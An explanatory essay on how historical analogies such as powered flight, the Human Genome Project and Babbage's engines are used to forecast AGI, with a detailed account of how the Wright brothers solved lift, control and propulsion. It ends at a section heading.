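# Historical analogies for AI progress: powered flight, the Human Genome Project and the step from science to engineering

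## What is being compared when AI is likened to an older technology?

Historical analogies for AI progress are arguments that use the record of an older technology to draw conclusions about artificial intelligence (AI). They come up most often in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so people look at what happened with other inventions.

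The best-known comparison is with flight. Birds flew long before people did, but the machines that got people into the air had propellers and fixed wings, so, on this argument, a machine that thinks need not copy the brain. Another common comparison is with the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the whole of human DNA. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil told Fortune that the project had done only 1 percent of its work after seven years and still finished on time, because the amount done doubled every year. At that rate, a project that is 1 percent done can be nearly finished. A third comparison is with Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computing engines in nineteenth-century England but never completed one. People cite him to show that a sound design may go unbuilt for generations.

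The lessons drawn from these cases conflict. People can cite the Human Genome Project to argue that AGI will come soon or Babbage to argue that it will take a long time, and retelling either story more vividly won't settle the disagreement. It helps to ask what the speaker wants the old case to prove and whether the features that mattered then are present now.

### What people mean by AGI

The definition above is one of several. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. It also lists a stricter definition, which requires AI to match the best human professionals, while others require it to match only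 the typical worker. Another definition scores AI against a well-educated adult across ten areas such as reasoning and memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 27 percent on this measure and its later GPT-5 scores 57 percent. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, and means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

People disagree about how far off AGI is partly because they are forecasting different things. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues report, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But people with similar training, the same data and the same definition still disagree, including about whether present methods can produce AGI at all.

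### Four claims that one old case might support

People use older technologies to argue for four kinds of claim about AI, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

One claim made by comparing AI to powered flight is that the goal is possible. Birds were already good evidence that something heavier than air could fly, and brains are good evidence that a physical object can think. The aeroplane showed that people could build a flying machine out of wood, cloth and metal.

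Daniel Kokotajlo makes a much more ambitious claim, about timing, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. He argues that flying machines arrived at about the time engines came to match bird muscle in power per unit of weight. He treats this ratio as a key variable, a measurable quantity that determines when an invention becomes possible. For AI, his candidates are the size of a neural network (a program made of many simple units whose connections are adjusted during training) and the length of its training. Together these largely determine training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. If the comparison holds, powerful AI should follow within a few years of developers being able to train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime.

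People have also drawn opposite lessons about method from powered flight. Kokotajlo argues that engineers could ignore most features of birds. The forum post *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* argues for studying birds and brains, noting that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time watching birds and tested simple models of lift in a wind tunnel before they built their aeroplane. Both can be right, since engineers can learn from a bird how a wing produces lift without giving the machine feathers. But this means that "flight shows that we need not copy nature" is too vague to guide research unless it specifies which parts of nature.

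Finally there are claims about the shape of progress: whether it comes as steady doubling, a sudden jump, or a long stall.

The genome supports one of these claims but not another. Kurzweil has written that the amount of genetic data doubled each year while the cost of sequencing halved, which is evidence about the shape of progress in reading DNA. In the same passage he says that finishing the sequence around 2003 only began the more daunting process of understanding it. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes the New York Times reporter Nicholas Wade, who wrote ten years after the announcement of the first draft that medicine had "yet to see any large part of the promised benefits". That verdict is old and may now be too harsh, but a ten-year lag is enough to show that medical benefits did not keep pace with sequencing. Someone who argues from the smooth doubling of sequence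 data to an early date for useful medicine has switched from a claim about the shape of progress to a claim about when it becomes useful. The same is true of arguing from the smooth growth of some AI measure to an early date for useful AI.

### From principle to wide use

A lot of the confusion about timing comes from the word "arrive", because an invention passes through at least four stages that could each count as its arrival. The principle is the scientific or mathematical idea that shows a device could work. A demonstration is the first device that works at all, however badly. Practical capability means the device is reliable and cheap enough for people to depend on, and wide use begins when many people do.

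The stored-program computer, for example, is the ancestor of nearly every computer today and keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. Its principle dates from 1936–7, when Alan Turing published the paper that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, introduced the mathematical concept of computability. In spring 1945 John von Neumann completed a draft design for a machine called EDVAC, and at the end of that year Turing finished a report that the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* describes as the first relatively complete specification of an electronic stored-program computer. The demonstration came in June 1948, when a small experimental computer at Manchester ran a stored program. Practical capability can fairly be dated to about 1950, by which time scientists at Cambridge were relying on such a machine for routine calculations. Wide use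 is harder to date, but if it means use in ordinary offices and homes, it took until the 1980s.

The computer took about twelve years to go from principle to demonstration, only a couple more to reach practical capability, and three decades to reach wide use. Even these numbers depend on which event counts as the start. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) points out that Babbage's machine was not electrical and that this made no theoretical difference, since all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. If Babbage already had the principle in the 1830s, the twelve years become more than a century. Anyone who quotes a single figure for how long the computer took has chosen a starting point, usually without mentioning it.

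Forecasts about AI have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it) from when it is deployed in common products and when it has measurable effects on society. In their example, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both predictions could be correct, even though they seem to conflict.

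### How an argument from analogy works

A speaker may mention the Wright brothers just to make a point vivid, not to argue for it. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* distinguishes this teaching use of analogy from suggesting that a thing might have some property and from supporting the belief that it does. Only the last use gives a forecast much support.

An argument from analogy starts with known similarities between one case (the source) and another (the target), and concludes that the target probably shares some further feature of the source. In a 1966 book, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse made such arguments easier to inspect by writing the two cases in parallel columns. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces her simplest example, in which someone wonders whether there are humans on the moon. The Earth and the moon are both spherical, a known similarity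 that philosophers call the positive analogy. The Earth has an atmosphere and the moon has none, a known difference called the negative analogy. The Earth has humans, but the moon's column has a question mark, which makes this the neutral analogy. The argument is meant to show that the moon has humans too.

Adding up the similarities and subtracting the differences doesn't show whether an analogy supports a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", for swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", for line segments. Yet the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so, because the similarity, though real, has nothing to do with the conclusion.

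Hesse therefore set three requirements. The two cases must share observable features. Those features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred. The known differences must not include anything essential to how the source works. In the moon example, the missing atmosphere rules out the analogy, whatever else the two bodies have in common, because people need to breathe.

Later philosophers found these rules a bit too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and correctly guessed that pointed metal rods would also attract lightning, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and this attraction. Hesse's first requirement also seems too narrow if it means that things must look alike. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different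 sets of elements, whether or not the elements are similar. The causal requirement is hard to do without in forecasting, though, because one coincidental match in dates gives no reason to expect another.

### Brains are to AI as birds are to aeroplanes

Kokotajlo's essay suits Hesse's columns well, because he wrote it in two columns himself. On one side a character called Shorty predicts AI from the growth of neural networks, and another called Longs objects that brains differ from such networks in many ways. On the other side the same two characters have the same quarrel about flying machines in the late 1800s. Sorted by Hesse's categories, and with a few differences that he does not stress, the comparison looks like this:

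| | Birds and aeroplanes | Brains and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | Evolution had already produced animals that fly | Evolution had already produced animals that think |
| | Engineers did not know how birds soared or stayed stable | Researchers do not know why brains learn from so little data |
| | Engines kept gaining power for their weight | Neural networks keep growing, and so does their training |
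| Known differences | Anyone could see whether a machine flew | Experts disagree about what would count as AGI |
| | Muscle and motor share a unit, power per weight | Brains and networks have no agreed common unit of size or training |
| Not yet known | Flight came at about the time engines matched bird muscle | Will AGI come soon after training matches a brain over a lifetime? |
| | Aeroplanes did without a bird's energy efficiency | Can AGI do without a brain's data efficiency? |

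The comparison meets the causal requirement, though more loosely for AI than for flight. In flight the link is physical. A machine with a weak, heavy engine can't stay up, and Kokotajlo points out that even very crude designs would fly with engines a hundred times more powerful for their weight. For AI, he relies on evidence that bigger networks perform better, and argues that extra size and training make it easier to find a design that works. But better performance on whatever researchers happen to measure isn't the same as progress toward a system that can do any cognitive task.

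Most of the real disagreement is about the requirement concerning essential differences. Brains and neural networks differ in many ways: they probably learn by different rules, and brains contain chemical signals and supporting cells that the networks leave out. Someone in 1895 could just as easily have listed the feathers and flapping wings of birds, neither of which turned out to be necessary for powered flight. Kokotajlo says that an objector has to show both that AI needs a given property of brains and that researchers won't find a way to supply it soon after networks become large enough. This test is close to Hesse's rule, applied to engineering.

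Kokotajlo also tries to write the best objection of this type. The objection is that AI that transforms the world would have to run companies or design new chips, and there isn't much data on such tasks. A slow learner would make a lot of expensive mistakes on the job, and by the time it had enough experience its skills might be out of date. So AI may need to learn as efficiently as people do, and decades of effort have not produced that. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it. One of his reasons is that somebody in 1895 could have said something equally plausible about energy efficiency or flight control, and would have been wrong.

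That reply seems too quick. It uses how flight turned out to dismiss a difference that, if real, would make flight a bad guide to AI. At most, it shows that objections of this sort sometimes fail.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways an analogy can make an idea "plausible". The idea may be worth taking seriously and investigating, or it may have a certain probability. Darwin used the breeding of farm animals in the weaker way, to argue that natural selection was probable "in some very slight degree" and deserved a test. Kokotajlo similarly calls flight weak evidence for his claim about when AI will arrive. He is much more confident that the mystery and complexity of the brain are almost no evidence against AI arriving soon. Readers who remember only the comparison between birds and aeroplanes can easily confuse these two claims.

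### One case or a whole class of cases

Everything in the table comes from a single case. Aristotle illustrated this pattern with an example. War against their neighbours the Phocians was bad for the Thebans, so war against neighbours is bad, so the Athenians should not fight their neighbours the Thebans. The last step is a deduction, and all the risk lies in generalising from one war to every war between neighbours. The flight argument generalises in the same way, from one invention to a rule about inventions with a model in nature, and then applies the rule to AI.

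The alternative is to start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to forecast from, and count how often the outcome occurred in it. That frequency is the base rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers had tried to match nature in twenty different ways and had succeeded within ten years of reaching the key variable in five of them. The base rate would be 25 percent, and flight would look like a lucky exception. If they had succeeded in eighteen, flight would be typical. Kokotajlo asks for this kind of study and says he would count a finding that flight was typical as strong evidence for short timelines.

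A reference class has its own problems. Someone has to choose it, and AGI could be grouped with machines that imitate animals, very large engineering projects, or ideas that looked sound on paper long before anyone could build them. Each choice may give a different base rate. Famous cases also tend to be successes, so a list drawn up from memory will probably make invention look easier than it was. Counting cases discards the causal detail that made the single case interesting. A frequency leaves out why engine power mattered to flight, for example, so it can't help someone ask whether compute matters to AI for a similar reason.

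Sarma and colleagues are more doubtful, and write that historical analogies are of limited value because AGI is unprecedented. But a few pages later they use the electrification of American factories, where productivity across the sector rose only two to four decades after the first adoption, to show that economic effects can lag far behind deployment. They then list reasons why AI might move faster. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because many earlier technologies have spread through an economy, but there are no earlier general-purpose minds that engineers built on purpose. The lack of precedent is therefore a strong objection to a predicted date for AGI's first appearance, but a much weaker one to an estimate of how long its economic effects will take to follow.

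## What did the Wright brothers have to solve?

In his argument about timing, Kokotajlo treats engine power per unit of weight as the quantity that decided when people could fly. An aeroplane does need a light engine, but it also needs wings that lift as much as the designer expects, propellers that turn the engine's power into thrust, and some way for the pilot to keep the machine level. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, solved all of these problems between 1899 and 1905. Their engine was unremarkable. A rival's machine fell into a river even though its engine had more than three times as much power for its weight as theirs.

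### What people knew by 1899

The principle of fixed-wing flight was already a century old. Around 1799 the English baronet George Cayley realised that a bird's wings both hold it up and drive it forward, and that a machine could use separate parts for these two jobs, with a fixed wing for lift and something else for the push. In 1804 he launched a small glider by hand from a hilltop, using gravity for the push, and in 1809 and 1810 he published his ideas.

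By the end of the century, experimenters knew much more about flight. The Wrights wrote to the Smithsonian Institution in 1899 and, according to NASA, received technical papers with equations for predicting lift and drag. Experimenters knew that lift grows in proportion to the area of the wing and to the square of the speed, so doubling the speed gives four times the lift. The German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had published tables of the lift from curved wings. In the United States, Octave Chanute had built a biplane glider and braced it like a railway bridge, which made it light and strong. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian, had flown an engine-driven machine without a pilot. Its best flight, in May 1896, covered 3,300 feet, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

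Nobody had a good way to control a flying machine with a person on board. Lilienthal balanced his gliders by swinging his body, and he died after a crash in 1896. Some of the published numbers were also wrong, and nobody had a usable theory for designing air propellers.

### Control before power

The Wrights decided early that control was the basic problem. The engineer Leonard Hobbs writes in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* that they thought wing shapes were a simpler matter that they could settle by experiment. They put off the engine because gravity could power their gliders. In a lecture in September 1901, Wilbur said that people already knew how to build engines light enough for flight. He added that several builders had made working motors that weighed about 9 pounds per horsepower, half the maximum he thought an aeroplane could fly with.

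The Wrights wanted the pilot to correct the flying machine's balance continually, as a cyclist does, while many other inventors wanted a machine that would steady itself. To stop a sideways roll, Wilbur proposed wing warping, which meant twisting the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other and produced more lift. The brothers tested this successfully in 1899 on a five-foot biplane kite, which also had an elevator, a surface for tipping the nose up or down.

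They were so confident in this result that they hardly tested the controls on their first full-sized glider. In *The Invention of the Airplane*, the cognitive scientists Bradshaw and Lienert describe how the brothers flew it in 1900 mostly as a kite, with nobody on board and the warping controls tied off. They measured the pull with a spring balance and found far less lift than they expected. Some of the shortfall was easy to explain, because they had been forced to use short spars and the wing's curve didn't match Lilienthal's. They corrected both faults in the 1901 glider, but it still produced much too little lift.

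### Why the 1901 glider disappointed

The Wrights predicted lift with this equation:

**lift = k × area × speed² × lift coefficient**

Lift is in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles per hour. The number k is the force of the air on a flat plate of one square foot moving face-on at one mile per hour. It is called Smeaton's coefficient, after an eighteenth-century engineer. The lift coefficient is the ratio of a wing's lift to the force on a flat plate of the same area, and it depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the oncoming air.

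Published values of k ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005. The Wrights adopted Lilienthal's value of 0.005, along with his tables. They designed the 1901 glider for a predicted lift of 250 pounds, enough to carry its own 100 pounds and a 150-pound pilot, in a wind of 15 miles per hour with the wings at 5 degrees to the wind.

After their flights the brothers concluded that k was closer to 0.0033. They were very nearly right, since the modern value is 0.00326. If nothing else in the equation changes, the prediction becomes:

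**250 × 0.0033 ÷ 0.005 = 165 pounds**

A designer who used the accepted value of k would have expected about 50% more lift than the wings would produce (0.005 ÷ 0.0033 ≈ 1.5).

The bad value of k explains only part of the missing lift, though people often treat it as the whole explanation. According to NASA, the 1901 glider developed only a third of the predicted lift, which would be about 83 pounds under the design conditions. Correcting k lowers the prediction from 250 pounds to 165, still twice what the glider achieved, so the rest of the error had to be in the lift coefficient. To make up for the missing lift by flying faster, the glider would have needed a wind of about 26 miles per hour instead of 15.

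### The wind tunnel and the 1902 glider

Before building a third glider, the Wrights looked for a way to test wings without one. They mounted a spare bicycle wheel on the handlebars of a bicycle, attached a small curved wing and a flat plate to it, and rode around Dayton to create wind. They set the curved wing at the angle where, according to Lilienthal's table, its lift should exactly balance the force on the plate. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission recounts that the wheel turned, so something in the calculation was wrong, but the setup was too crude to measure the error. NASA's *1901 bicycle tests* explains that the brothers built a wind tunnel because they could control the conditions inside it.

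The balance that held the models in the tunnel compared the lift of a small wing directly with the force on a flat plate in the same stream of air. The ratio of the two forces is the lift coefficient, so the brothers no longer needed to know k or the exact wind speed to measure it.

Accounts differ on how many wings they tested. The National Park Service says they tried more than 200 surfaces in about two months at the end of 1901. NASA says they ran quick preliminary tests on 100 to 200 models, then detailed tests on about 30, in which they changed only one feature at a time. By either count, using models was much faster than testing full-sized gliders, because no one could have built and flown even 30 of those in a single autumn.

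The tests showed that long, narrow wings work better than short, broad ones. They also partly explained the mystery about Lilienthal's figures, which were correct for his own wings, with their short span and elliptical outline, but which the Wrights had applied to long rectangular wings. The brothers now had coefficients that suited the wings they meant to build, and used them to design the 1902 glider.

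The glider had enough lift, but it had a new fault. When the pilot twisted the wings to raise the lower side, that side gained drag as well as lift. The drag slowed that side and could swing the glider round towards the ground. The brothers had added a fixed upright tail to prevent this, but it sometimes made the swing worse. They solved the problem by making the tail a movable rudder and connecting it to the wing-warping control, so that the rudder countered the swing. The pilot could now control all three of the glider's rotations: nose up or down, nose left or right, and rolling from side to side. Bradshaw and Lienert call it the first successful aircraft with this kind of control.

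### Propellers and the power to turn them

The Wrights had hardly any propeller theory to draw on, so they developed their own. They reasoned that a propeller blade is a wing that travels in a circle, with its lift pointing forwards instead of up. This let them reuse what they had learned about wings in the wind tunnel. *Flying bicycles (2005)*, a study of how the brothers thought, treats the step from wings to propellers as a case of reasoning by analogy. The analogy was much safer than most because the same physical forces act on wings and propellers, and the brothers could check the result.

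How much power did they need? In level flight the thrust has to equal the drag, and useful power is drag multiplied by speed. One horsepower is enough to overcome 375 pounds of drag at one mile per hour. Since a propeller wastes some of the engine's power, the engine has to supply:

**horsepower = drag × speed ÷ (375 × propeller efficiency)**

The powered 1903 Flyer weighed 605 pounds, or 750 pounds with a 145-pound pilot. The National Park Service's *The Wright Flyer* gives its airspeed as 31 miles per hour. A data sheet, *1903 Wright Flyer Specifications Isometric 11x17*, gives a load of 1.47 pounds per square foot of wing, which implies a wing area of about 510 square feet. With these figures, the lift equation requires a lift coefficient of about 0.46. With the old value of k, the Wrights would have thought 0.31 was enough.

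If drag was one-seventh of the weight, or 107 pounds, and the propellers turned three-quarters of the engine's power into useful work, the airplane needed roughly 107 × 31 ÷ (375 × 0.75), or just under 12 horsepower. Both fractions are round assumptions, not measurements. If drag was one-sixth of the weight, the airplane needed nearly 14 horsepower.

The brothers had set themselves a lower target of at least 8 horsepower from an engine of no more than 200 pounds, as Simanaitis (2018) reports in *The Wright 1903 Engine Part 1*. They wrote to manufacturers, but soon began building an engine themselves with their mechanic, Charles Taylor. Work started just before Christmas 1902, and the engine ran the following February. It had four cylinders in an aluminium casting, and petrol dripped into an open-ended can instead of a proper carburettor. Orville later calculated that the engine had delivered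 12.05 horsepower at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, where the brothers flew.

The extra power probably mattered. At 8 horsepower, the same propellers could have overcome only about 73 pounds of drag at 31 miles per hour, less than a tenth of the Flyer's weight. The Wrights needed an adequate engine rather than an outstanding one, but the margin was thin if the assumed drag is roughly right.

On 17 December 1903 Orville flew 120 feet in 12 seconds. His ground speed was only 7 miles per hour because he was flying into a wind of about 24. The longest of the day's four flights lasted 59 seconds. A gust then wrecked the machine. In the previous section's terms, this was a demonstration, still far from a practical capability.

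The brothers needed two more years of flying near Dayton to develop an aeroplane that could turn, circle and stay up until its fuel ran low. According to Hobbs, one engine of the same basic design, producing between 15 and 21 horsepower, powered all the flights of 1904 and 1905. In October 1905 Wilbur flew about 24 miles.

### Maxim and Langley had more power

Two inventors with more money than the Wrights, whose bicycle business brought in at most about $3,000 a year, had concentrated on engines. One of them, Hiram Maxim, known for his machine gun, spent £20,000 on a steam-powered machine that weighed four tons and had wings more than a hundred feet across. In 1894 he ran it along an 1,800-foot track with guard rails to keep it from rising far. According to Bradshaw and Lienert, it lifted about two feet, broke a rail and came to a stop, and Maxim never tested it again.

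Maxim had shown that an engine could lift an enormous machine off the ground, but he had not learned how anyone would fly it. The historian Charles Gibbs-Smith called inventors like him chauffeurs, because they expected to drive a machine into the air much like a car along a road. He contrasted them with airmen, who learned to fly gliders first.

Langley is the more informative comparison, because he and the Wrights both tried to fly petrol-powered aircraft in the same year. His assistant Charles Manly rebuilt an engine designed by the car maker Stephen Balzer, and Langley put it in the Aerodrome, a full-sized version of his earlier models.

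| | Power (horsepower) | Weight (pounds) | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Wrights asked for | at least 8 | at most 200 | at most 25 |
| The Wrights' engine, 1903 | 12 | 170 | 14.2 |
| Langley's engine, 1903 | 52.4 | 207.5 | 4.0 |

The figures for Langley's engine come from *Selected Early Engines* (McCutcheon, 2022). Google Arts & Culture gives an even better ratio of 2.4 pounds per horsepower, probably because it leaves out items such as the cooling water. By either figure, Langley's engine was far lighter for its power than the Wrights'. Theirs was also heavier for its power than the motors Wilbur had mentioned in his 1901 lecture, so even an ordinary builder could have done better.

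Manly tried twice in 1903 to fly the Aerodrome from a launcher over the Potomac River. According to the Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)*, the machine caught on the launcher both times and fell into the water. Manly nearly drowned in the second attempt, on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

Langley's launcher may well have caused the crashes, and a good launch in 1903 might have given him the first short flight. It wouldn't have given him a useful aeroplane, because the Aerodrome had other problems. According to museum text reproduced on the web page *Langley Aerodrome A*, he had simply enlarged his models, and their structure and controls did not suit a machine big enough for a person. Other pilots got a modified Aerodrome into the air in 1914, but even with an 80-horsepower engine, none could turn it by more than a few degrees.

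### Why the Wrights' way of working succeeded

Bradshaw and Lienert collected records of 85 gliders and aeroplanes built up to 1909. Inventors other than the Wrights tested 39 of these up to 1906, and only four flew further than 300 feet. *Invention and Artificial Intelligence*, by Bradshaw, finds that the trend for these other inventors sloped slightly downwards between 1799 and 1905. The Wrights, by contrast, started near the top of the range and kept improving.

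The usual explanations don't account for this very well. The Wrights worked as a team, but so did the Lilienthal brothers and Langley and Manly. They were good at building light structures, but so was Chanute. Many other inventors were also short of money. The Wrights' interest in active control did set them apart, but it can't explain how they found better wings or designed better propellers.

Bradshaw and Lienert argue that the difference lay in how the brothers searched. Most inventors designed a complete machine, took it to a field and tried to fly it. They had to choose features such as the number of wings, their arrangement, their curve and span, and the position of the tail. Counting only the options that early inventors tried for nine such features gives 12,960,000 possible designs. Few of these would fly, and an inventor can't learn much from a failed test about what to change. If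 a glider lands after 80 feet, the cause may be poor wings, too much drag, a mistake by the pilot or a drop in the wind.

In 1896, Chanute tried to speed up this kind of search by building a glider with six pairs of wings that he could move around on the body. He rearranged them until the glider flew 82 feet, then added another surface above the wings and reached 188 feet. The glider flew farther, but he had little idea of what each pair of wings contributed.

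The Wrights divided the problem into producing enough lift, producing enough thrust and giving the pilot control of the aeroplane. They set a numerical target for each part and, where possible, tested it on its own. When a wing did badly in a wind tunnel, they could rule out every design that might have used it. The lift equation also let them predict how a large wing would behave from a model a few inches long.

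The targets also gave the Wrights a stricter test than distance flown. Their 1901 glider flew nearly as well as anything anyone had built, but it fell so far short of their calculations that they were discouraged and turned to wind tunnel tests. By 1903 they trusted their numbers enough to write a press release announcing success before they left for Kitty Hawk.

Bradshaw and Lienert's point about feedback is convincing, and the Wrights' wind tunnel is the best evidence for it. The figure of nearly 13 million designs overstates how hard the search was, since inventors did not pick combinations at random and many combinations would have behaved alike. The Wrights were also the only team to succeed before 1906, so nobody can say how often less talented inventors would have succeeded with the same method.

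The method also depended on knowing which functions the machine needed, because an inventor can't test functions one at a time without knowing what they are. Bradshaw and Lienert acknowledge that Cayley had supplied most of that knowledge a hundred years earlier, when he separated lift from propulsion.

Testing the parts doesn't reveal every problem either. The Wrights' 1899 kite showed that twisting the wings would roll the machine, but only by piloting the 1902 glider did they discover that the twist could also swing it into the ground. They found later problems by flying the whole machine too. Bradshaw and Lienert therefore seem too generous when they say that the brothers had largely solved control with the kite.

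## What does the history of flight imply for AI?

AI researchers have compared their work to flight since about 1960, and they have drawn incompatible lessons from it. Some used the comparison to argue that thinking machines were possible, and others to argue that the field needed faster computers, better theory or a different goal. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay goes further and makes a claim about timing, which people can now partly check because developers have trained AI models with more computation than a human brain probably performs in thirty years.

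### What AI researchers used flight to prove

Paul Armer of RAND was among the first to compare AI with flight. He did so in *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, in reply to people who thought machines could never be intelligent. A bibliography reproduced in Ptak (2011) dates the paper to September 1960 and a magazine version to March 1963. Campaigne used flight similarly in *TIME IS*, quoting Leonardo da Vinci, who wrote that a bird is an instrument that works by mathematical law and that people can copy. Campaigne expected the dispute over whether machines can think to fade as people learned more about machines and rational behaviour.

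This is only a claim about possibility. Da Vinci was right about birds, but he wrote some four hundred years before the Wrights flew.

Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, used flight to explain why AI was progressing so slowly. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated that the human visual system does the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations on a million-pixel image every second. A PDP-10, then common in AI laboratories, needed about 160 seconds for one such operation. The brain was therefore about 1.6 million times faster at seeing (10,000 × 160), or perhaps 100,000 times faster if a program could skip some of the work. Moravec thought trying to build AI on such machines was like trying to fly with a weak engine. He wrote that with enough power even a shingle will fly, and that engineers can refine the aerodynamics once they have some bad aeroplanes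 to learn from.

His example of an underpowered machine, Langley's steam-powered aircraft, was a poor choice. Langley's steam model flew well in 1896, and the full-sized machine that fell into the Potomac had the best engine of its day.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, doubted in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the field's existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. He thought existing computers could probably reach that level if someone programmed them well enough, though he allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase. He also noted that a slow computer only makes people wait. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, to process one picture as fully as the brain does. Moravec had already used several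 times that much computer time, so if brute force could solve vision, he should have been able to demonstrate it.

This is a good reply to anyone who says the right program already exists and just needs a faster machine. It is a weaker reply to Moravec's other point, that people find the right program by trying many wrong ones, because a researcher who has to wait two days for each picture won't try very many.

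Moravec's evidence improved later. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he observed that research robots had for decades run on computers that performed about one million instructions per second, but that from about 1990 this rose to 10 million, 100 million and then a billion. In the same decade, robots began to map unfamiliar offices, and vehicles drove themselves across whole countries with little help. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) treats this as a general pattern in which AI improves as fast as researchers get faster hardware. The timing fits, but programs also improved over those years, so the timing doesn't show how much of the gain came from hardware.

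His 1976 forecast also shows that a forecaster can pick the right key variable and still be misled. He thought electronics could close the gap with the brain in about a decade. But according to his account in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, AI computers had become much cheaper by the mid-1980s but no faster. Forecasting the computing power researchers will have requires assumptions about how much they will spend as well as what engineers can build.

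Moravec wanted machines first and theory later. The neuroscientist David Marr drew nearly the opposite lesson from flight in his 1982 book *Vision*. He argued that nobody could understand flight by studying feathers alone, because feathers and wing shapes make sense only to someone who understands aerodynamics. Likewise, he thought researchers should work out what problem the visual system solves before they study its neurons. The Wrights' history falls somewhere between the two views. They flew fifteen years before Ludwig Prandtl published a satisfactory theory of finite wings, but they already knew what to measure because they had a lift equation.

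In *Intelligence Without Representation*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) mocked his own field with a story in which flight researchers from the 1890s travel forward in time, spend a few hours in the cabin of a Boeing 747, and go home to copy what they saw. They work hard on reclining seats and double-glazed windows. They make the seat frames of solid steel, reasoning that weight can't matter if such a heavy aeroplane can fly. Brooks was criticizing AI research that copied the most noticeable parts of human thought and divided the work among specialists who never had to make a whole system function. He preferred to build simple but complete robots and add abilities one at a time. His robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision.

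Four years later, Hayes and Ford's *Turing Test Considered Harmful* used flight to argue against AI's best-known goal, the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. They compared this to requiring an aeroplane that nobody could tell from a bird. No aircraft could pass, since none can land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea, but some can fly at three times the speed of sound. To pass the Turing test, a machine would have to hide its superhuman abilities, which they likened to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. In their account, flight advanced quickly once engineers gave up imitation and pursued goals such as lift and control, which the Wrights tackled one at a time.

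They are right about the goal but a bit too hard on imitation as a method. Cayley got the idea of separating lift from propulsion by thinking about birds. Language models are also awkward for their view, because developers train these models to predict text that people wrote. This imitates human output, though not the brain's mechanism, and it proved a very productive way to start.

### Why an intricate brain is poor evidence that AI is hard

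Kokotajlo's main argument challenges the evidence people often give for thinking that powerful AI must be far off: that the brain has some important property which nobody knows how to give to a machine and which evolution took a long time to produce. Kokotajlo asks whether human brains would look any different if a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, were enough for powerful AI.

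He thinks not, for several reasons. A brain ten times bigger would use far more energy and make birth and movement harder, so evolution would favour clever tricks that fit in a small brain. A childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances to kill the young, so evolution would favour built-in instincts over leaving everything to learning. Natural selection acts on millions of animals over millions of generations anyway, so intricate improvements required little extra trial and error. Some of the brain's complexity may also have nothing to do with ability. A brilliant animal with no built-in drives might never reproduce, so many instincts may exist to direct an animal's abilities toward the right goals.

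An observation that is almost equally likely under two views hardly favours either. Suppose someone starts out thinking AI is equally likely to be easy or hard. Suppose too that a brain would certainly be intricate if AI were hard, and would be intricate with 95 percent probability if AI were easy. Both numbers are invented. On seeing that the brain is intricate, this person should lower the probability that AI is easy from 50 percent to 0.95 ÷ 1.95, or about 49 percent.

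This part of the argument seems right to sceptics and enthusiasts only if they accept those likelihoods, which are hard to dispute.

Moravec noted in 1976 that surplus neurons use up an animal's energy, so evolution packs the remaining ones into efficient assemblies. McCarthy added that engineers can reach some designs that evolution can't. The brain's intricacy is therefore no reason to rule out a simple design for AI, though neither point shows that one exists.

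An objection about a particular property can still succeed if it passes both parts of Kokotajlo's test by showing that AI needs the property and that researchers won't supply it soon. Kokotajlo sketches an argument for the second part about data efficiency. In his sketch, bigger networks learn from less data, but the improvement is too slow for networks a few hundred times larger to match people. Small brains also learn efficiently, so size is probably not what networks lack. If researchers have failed for decades to make small networks learn efficiently, another decade with large ones may not help. Kokotajlo made up these claims to be plausible, didn't check them, and suspected that some were false.

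### Did engines decide when people flew?

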